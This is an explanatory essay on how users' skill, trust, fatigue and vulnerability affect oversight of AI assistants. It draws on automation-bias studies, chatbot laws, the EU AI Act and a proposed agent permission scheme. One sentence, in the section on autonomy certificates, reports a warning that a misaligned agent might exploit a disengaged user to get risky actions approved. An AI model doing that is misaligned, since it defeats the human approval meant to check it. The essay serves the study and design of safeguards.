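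Even an alert reader will accept many errors if they have only the assistant's wording to go on. To catch more of them, the reader needs to know the subject or check another source. Skill is harder to use as a condition for an assistant than for a car, because it depends on the question. A driver's skill is much the same from one trip to the next, but a doctor who asks about a drug and then about inheritance tax goes from expert to beginner.

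#### Doctors given wrong advice

Expertise only partly protects people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

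Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The flawed set contained errors in half of the cases. If those errors did no harm in the other half, they lowered accuracy by an average of about 23 percentage points in the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether either group would have done better with no assistant.

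*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that grouped radiologists by experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
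|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right and differed greatly only when the suggestions were wrong, so a test with a reliable system would hardly have distinguished them. In practice, a supervisor's skill matters when the system fails, which is also when that skill is hardest to measure. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the percentages wouldn't apply directly to a hospital.

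The people an assistant helps most may also be the most exposed to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of that improvement disappeared. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree more often with wrong AI output. It adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify, and that explaining the answer doesn't reliably help. A rule that allowed only experts to use an assistant would therefore exclude the people who gain most from it.

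Human oversight can catch a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these errors, and doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists were working in their own field, and they described many of the fabrications as mild.

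Doctors can also rely on an assistant too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. A general warning to distrust AI could make this problem worse.

### Users misjudge how much the assistant helps

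If people could tell when an assistant was helping them, its developers could ask them. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

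Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economists and machine-learning experts also predicted large savings, so people who weren't doing the work didn't judge the effect any better.

The tools have since improved. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the results probably understate the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

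Someone who believed in 2025 that AI made them faster may have been wrong then but right a year later, without changing their mind. Similarly, a software update to a car can change how well a driver's trust matches what the car can do, even if the driver trusts it as much as before.

People may still overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time for a task by two-thirds. The respondents and tools differ from those in the experiments, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But METR's own staff estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work than any other group did. METR suspects this is because the staff know about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups.

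### Learning less while getting the work done

An assistant can also affect the skill a person needs to supervise it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% difference, and was not significantly faster on average. The largest gap was in debugging. This is the ability to find and explain errors, which an approver needs most. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

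The way people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
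| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Among participants who had AI write the code, those who then asked about it scored more than twice as high as those who only delegated. The amount of code the assistant wrote would therefore be a poor measure of what a user had learned. However, the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions.

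A much larger study found a similar result but provides weaker evidence of cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style associated with AI was correlated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to teams for two elite contests. This may be because qualifying for such contests filters out people who use AI as a substitute for practice. If so, a test without AI can distinguish between users whose assisted work looks the same.

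Ordinary usage records can't replace such a test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records show how people use the skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. The developer of an assistant may have years of records about a user and still not know what that user could do without the assistant. The paper also warns that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

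#### Losing an existing skill

The best-known evidence of people losing a skill, as opposed to learning less, comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera. Their clinics had introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. In the 1,443 colonoscopies studied that were done without the tool, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the tool's introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

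That is a relative fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational, and changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could have contributed. The tool is also specialised: it analyses the same images the doctor sees and marks where to look, whereas a general-purpose assistant answers questions and carries out tasks. The result gives a reason to look for skill loss among users of general-purpose assistants, but the study did not measure it in them.

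In contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that, among six endoscopists, those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. Six people are too few to settle the question. The effect may also depend on whether doctors start using the tool during training or after years of working without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that long-term evidence on both learning and deskilling is still scarce.

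### People whom a conversation may harm

An approver's or reader's state affects whether they catch an error. The same answer may also harm a person at risk more than it harms others, so the severity $S$ in the earlier risk formula depends on the person as well as the circumstances. A strict diet plan might be harmless to most readers but dangerous to somebody with an eating disorder, even if every statement in it is accurate.

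*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably because these conversations are so rare.

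In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (June 2025), Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude as emotional or personal, including coaching and counselling, and fewer than 0.5% as companionship or romantic roleplay. This covers a broader range of use than OpenAI's figures. Anthropic also reported shares of conversations, while OpenAI counted people, so the figures don't show which assistant has more vulnerable users. Users generally sounded slightly more positive by the end of the emotional or personal conversations, though that doesn't establish a lasting benefit.

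It is harder to show that using an assistant harms people. In a four-week trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people different types of daily conversation with ChatGPT. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it for longer.

As with drowsiness alarms, most flags from a distress detector would probably be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 90% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and 1% of everyone else. If OpenAI's rate applied, 150 of 100,000 users would show such signs. The detector would flag 135 of them and about 1,000 others, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. Offering a crisis line to the wrongly flagged users does little harm, but cutting them off from the assistant could harm them.

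## Could an AI assistant's permissions depend on its user's state?

Some AI assistants already treat users differently if they seem to be under 18 or in distress. These features mainly affect what the assistant writes and how long a session lasts. None of the laws below requires an agent to check that its user is alert before it sends money or deletes files. The best default is to make such actions reversible and to test the user only before the few that can't be undone.

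### What assistants already detect

ChatGPT estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses the age of the account, the times of day the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to a teen version, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

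OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that reminds users to take breaks, handles subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders more cautiously, and can notify a linked parent in some high-risk situations. It can also suggest a study mode that asks guiding questions if a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, which is the closest any of these features comes to protecting a user's skill.

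Age prediction makes errors in both directions. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, though OpenAI may have improved it since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults ended up in the teen version.

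Signs of distress are a separate trigger, which applies to adults too. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had started moving sensitive conversations to safer models and had added break reminders to long sessions. Clinicians who compared answers found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They judged only the answers, so the result doesn't show whether users in distress fared better. There seems to be no published trial of the break reminders.

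The alerts to parents have done badly in outside tests. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which adults posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. Even an hour of conversation about self-harm produced no alert. *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in December the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another advocacy group, found that alerts were inconsistent across four countries. Staged conversations like these can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails for real teenagers or how many false alerts it sends.

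### Chatbot laws in California and New York

California and New York have both passed laws on "companion" chatbots. California's first (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its second, Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

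The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) set out the state's older duties. The state's new law, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 law | Any user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| California, 2025 law | The company knows the user is a minor | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours |
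| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | The user is a child, or the company hasn't determined the user's age | At most one hour per session and two hours per day; memory of past conversations and push notifications off |
| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | A credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm | Notify a linked parent, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line |
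| New York, since November 2025 | Any conversation | A notice at the start, and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human |
| New York, since November 2025 | Any user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| New York, from January 2027 | The company hasn't established that the user is an adult | No use of twelve features, including flattery, personal opinions and claims to have emotions |

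These laws cover more than apps bought for companionship. California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. New York's definition is broader and includes almost any generative system that holds a continuing conversation.

The two-hour daily limit resembles a pilot's duty limit more than a test of fitness. It applies equally to a rested child and an exhausted one, and it counts only time with one company's chatbots, so a child who reaches the limit can switch to a competitor's. Adam's Law also repeals the older reminder for minors, apparently in January 2027, six months before the new limits start.

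The two states differ on whether an assistant should remember a child's condition. New York bars it from using anything about a minor's health or well-being that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, if a child mentions an eating disorder on Monday, the assistant can't take it into account when the child asks for a diet plan on Thursday. California turns memory off by default except for information needed to keep the child safe, which seems the better rule.

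New York's categories may also be hard to apply. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says that several are broadly worded or undefined. A company could reasonably wonder whether "well done" counts as flattery. Most of these duties haven't started, so nobody can yet know whether they reduce harm.

### What the EU requires of an overseer

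The EU's AI Act focuses more on the person supervising a system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

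These articles cover skill and, to a degree, trust calibration, but they don't require the overseer to be rested or attentive when the system acts. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still did worse when that output contained errors.

The duties also do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, in some cases, 2 August 2028. Even then, a general-purpose assistant that tidies somebody's files would not normally be high-risk.

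An employer could probably use a camera to check whether the person approving an agent's payments is sleepy without breaking the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions, though EU data protection law would still apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 counts anger and shame as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. Its example is systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. That example may not extend to office workers, and recitals guide interpretation but don't create rights of their own.

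Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes how a person types but not what they write. An office assistant could therefore respond when an employee writes that they are desperate, but couldn't infer frustration from their typing rhythm.

Political calls for human control have been less specific than the Act. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's call in November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these headings specifies what condition the human should be in, so somebody who has clicked "approve" 50 times without reading would still count as the human in control.

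### What the user has to do at each level of autonomy

The table lists the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* alongside the SAE scale. Its third column adds what each role seems to require of the person.

| Level and role | How the work is divided | What the user must be able to do | Nearest SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Do the task, or at least plan it | 1 |
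| 2, collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | Decide what to delegate, and notice bad work | 2 |
| 3, consultant | The agent leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | Know the answers to its questions | None |
| 4, approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Judge a request after a long time doing something else | 3 |
| 5, observer | The user can only watch, or switch everything off | Notice an emergency | 4 or 5 |

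The comparison with cars fails at the highest levels of autonomy. A car at SAE Level 4 or 5 must reach a safe state without its user's help, but a Level 5 agent has no such requirement. The user's only control is an emergency off-switch, which is of little use if the user is asleep.

Lowering an agent's autonomy when its user is tired or inexpert gives that user more to do. Level 1 demands the most, because the user has to plan the whole task. Dropping a confused user from Level 4 to Level 1 is rather like switching off steering assistance when the driver is nodding off. It would be better to leave the agent doing the work and reduce the harm it can do without a competent decision.

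*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, in which an independent body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. The limit would depend on the agent's technical specification and its environment, and a change to either could invalidate the certificate. Like the usual operational design domain, the proposal omits the user's condition, even though the paper names careless "rubber stamping" as an open problem at Level 4 and warns that a misaligned agent might exploit a disengaged user to get risky actions approved.

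A certificate could include the user's qualifications as a third condition, at least where an employer can verify them. Other frameworks that adopt the levels may well repeat their omissions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of companies' own agents, has already adopted the five levels and cites the SAE scale as an example of how such levels can serve as a basis for regulation.

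### A specification for one agent

An agent that works for the owner of a small business might be able to draft text, delete files and pay bills. The table shows one possible set of rules for it, with invented thresholds.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Evidence of competence needed | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes, until somebody sends it or acts on it | None | Draft it anyway, and mark the facts to check |
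| Move files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | Yes, for 30 days | The user has opened the list of files | Smaller batch: move 20 files, then wait until the user has looked at them |
| Delete files permanently | No | The user has opened a backup copy in the past day | Comprehension check: ask what will be lost, and use the bin if the answer is wrong |
| Pay up to £200 a day in total to accounts the business has paid before | Often, if the recipient cooperates | A normal sign-in | Refusal until the user signs in |
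| Make any other payment of up to £2,000 | Often not | The user types the amount and recipient from their own records | Delay of 24 hours, during which the user can cancel |
| Make any other payment above £2,000 | Often not | The same, and the user has confirmed the account details by phone | Second approver, and refusal if there isn't one |

Suppose the owner asks the agent at one in the morning to pay a builder's invoice for £4,800. The invoice gives new bank details, a common sign of fraud. The owner types the amount and the builder's name correctly but hasn't phoned the builder, so the payment waits for a business partner. Later that morning, the partner calls the number on an old invoice and learns that the new details are false.

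The agent did not have to estimate how tired the owner was. The typing check would not have been enough by itself, because the owner was copying accurately from a forged invoice. A competence check has to test for the relevant mistake, which here was being wrong about whose account it was.

#### Where to set the limit

A check costs the user time, so it should apply only where it prevents enough loss. Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is wrong, $m_0$ the share of wrong payments the user misses without the check, $m_1$ the share missed with it, $L$ the loss from a wrong payment and $c$ the cost of checking. The check is worthwhile if

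$$p\,(m_0 - m_1)\,L > c.$$

For illustration, if 1% of payments are wrong, the check reduces the share of these that the user misses from 80% to 50%, and the user's time costs 50p, then the check pays for itself on payments above about £167. On the £4,800 invoice, it would save £14.40 on average, before subtracting the cost of the user's time. The benefit depends on $m_0 - m_1$, the reduction in the miss rate, so a check that people click through has no benefit, whatever the size of the payment.

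#### Closing the gaps

The £200 limit has to apply to the day's total. Otherwise the agent could pay the £4,800 to a familiar account in 24 instalments without triggering any check. The limits should also be enforced outside the agent, for example in the bank account and the file system, so the agent can't exceed them if it misreads its instructions.

Batch sizes need similar care. Breaking 3,000 files into batches of 20 would produce 150 approval requests, and the user would likely stop reading them. The first batch should serve as a sample. If the user looks at it and is satisfied, the assistant can move the rest to the bin together.

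Drafting is the safest of the three powers only if the danger comes from acting. If a user asks for a farewell letter and the conversation suggests that they are thinking of suicide, the agent should respond to that before it writes anything, even though a draft is easy to delete.

### Do prompts that force people to think work?

The specification relies partly on making people think before they approve something. Researchers call techniques that do this *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal while a simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. One version made people decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

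People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these forcing functions than when the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that follows its users' preferences would tend to remove the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. The experiment didn't test whether tiredness makes people less willing to think hard, but if it does, the designs may be least helpful to tired users, who need them most.

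Making people commit to an answer first can also cause them to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not the tool was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower. The study was small, but it suggests that the step made people more attached to their own answers without making them better at judging the tool's.

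The experiment closest to an agent's approval requests used ordinary computer pop-ups. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) got people used to a repeated dialog box, then put critical information in a field that had never mattered before. Some versions delayed the user's response to draw attention to that field. People who saw these versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw a plain dialog.

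Forcing functions therefore seem to work even on people who are clicking out of habit. But if they tripled the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught late in a session, from about 5% to 15%, the other 85% would still get through. Forcing functions are worth adding to a rare, irreversible action, but they can't make it safe to approve hundreds of actions a day.

### Sense the user, test the user, or make the action safe

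An assistant could *sense* the user's state continuously, as a driver monitor does. It could *test* the user when they make a decision, as in the typing check above. Or its designers could make the action *safe* whatever the user's state, as with the 30-day bin.

Sensing a user's state is least reliable when an agent most needs it, which is while the user is approving actions. A camera may detect closed eyes, but a person whose eyes are closed isn't approving anything. Late hours and slow typing are ambiguous signs of fatigue, because a night-shift nurse may be wide awake at four in the morning. Even a perfect measure of alertness wouldn't show whether the user understands the command on the screen.

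A test avoids most of this guesswork, because its questions are about the decision itself. It can also catch several problems at once, since a person who is tired, inexpert or over-trusting may fail it. Cars can't test drivers this way, because a driver approaching an obstacle has no time to answer questions. But people can learn to pass tests without paying attention, as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel, and they can paste the questions into another assistant. Tests should therefore be rare, and their questions should vary.

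Making the action safe requires the least from the user, so it should come first. It works best for files, where keeping a copy is easy, and quite well for payments that can wait a day. But a delayed payment may miss a deadline, and a deleted file stays in the bin even if somebody wanted it gone for privacy. The approach also protects only against harms that designers anticipated.

The order changes for a user in a crisis. A company can't undo a harmful conversation the way it can restore a file deleted within the last 30 days, and a comprehension test would be useless or cruel. Of the three, only sensing can help in time, but its errors are a good reason to keep the response gentle when the signal is weak.

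### Objections to gating an assistant

Adults are entitled to make bad decisions, even when they are tired. Banks don't check whether customers are rested before processing their payments, and a company that refuses a lawful request because it has judged the user unfit is claiming an authority that nobody gave it. This is a serious objection to refusing a request but a much weaker one to delaying it, because a user who still wants to make a payment the next day can do so.

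Users could also set the rules themselves while they are clear-headed. OpenAI already offers adults optional safety settings, according to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Such a setting protects people only if they can't switch it off on impulse. British online gambling rules let customers lower a deposit limit at once but make them wait 24 hours to raise it. An agent's spending limit could work the same way. The argument from personal freedom is weak where other people would bear the loss, as when an employee approves payments from a company's account.

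The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. To estimate users' states, a company has to look for patterns in the timing, style and subject of their messages, and the result could interest an employer or insurer. A test doesn't require this monitoring, because the agent can ask its question, act on the answer and delete it. Tests don't help with distress, which an assistant can detect only from the conversation. But the assistant has to process the conversation anyway to reply, so most of the added loss of privacy comes from storing the conclusion or passing it on, and rules on sensing should concentrate on those two steps. New York, for instance, requires companies to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

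Some inferences will be wrong, and the people affected may have to give up more privacy to correct them. An adult whom ChatGPT places in the teen version can get out by giving a verification company a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says that it never receives either and that the verification company deletes them within seven days, but a user may still object to having to prove their age. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York will require at least one method that doesn't rely on a government identity document. Tests can also give wrong results. Someone with dyslexia might fail a typing check despite understanding the payment, so users should be able to answer another way, such as by speaking.

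Even a correct inference can cut people off from help they need. Under Adam's Law, only a parent can change a child's time limits, so a 17-year-old with no linked parent can't extend the two-hour limit to revise for an exam. A company may also choose to apply the protections to everyone instead of checking ages. An adult would then have the same limit until the company actually knew they weren't a child. The rule is meant for children, but it would seriously burden a disabled adult who relies on an assistant to deal with letters and forms.

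The best reply is to restrict the dangerous action and leave the rest of the assistant working. The small business owner could still draft letters and sort files while the £4,800 was on hold. A user in distress should be able to keep talking, with a crisis line on the screen, even if the agent won't move their savings that night. A limit on total time stops the harmless uses along with the harmful ones.
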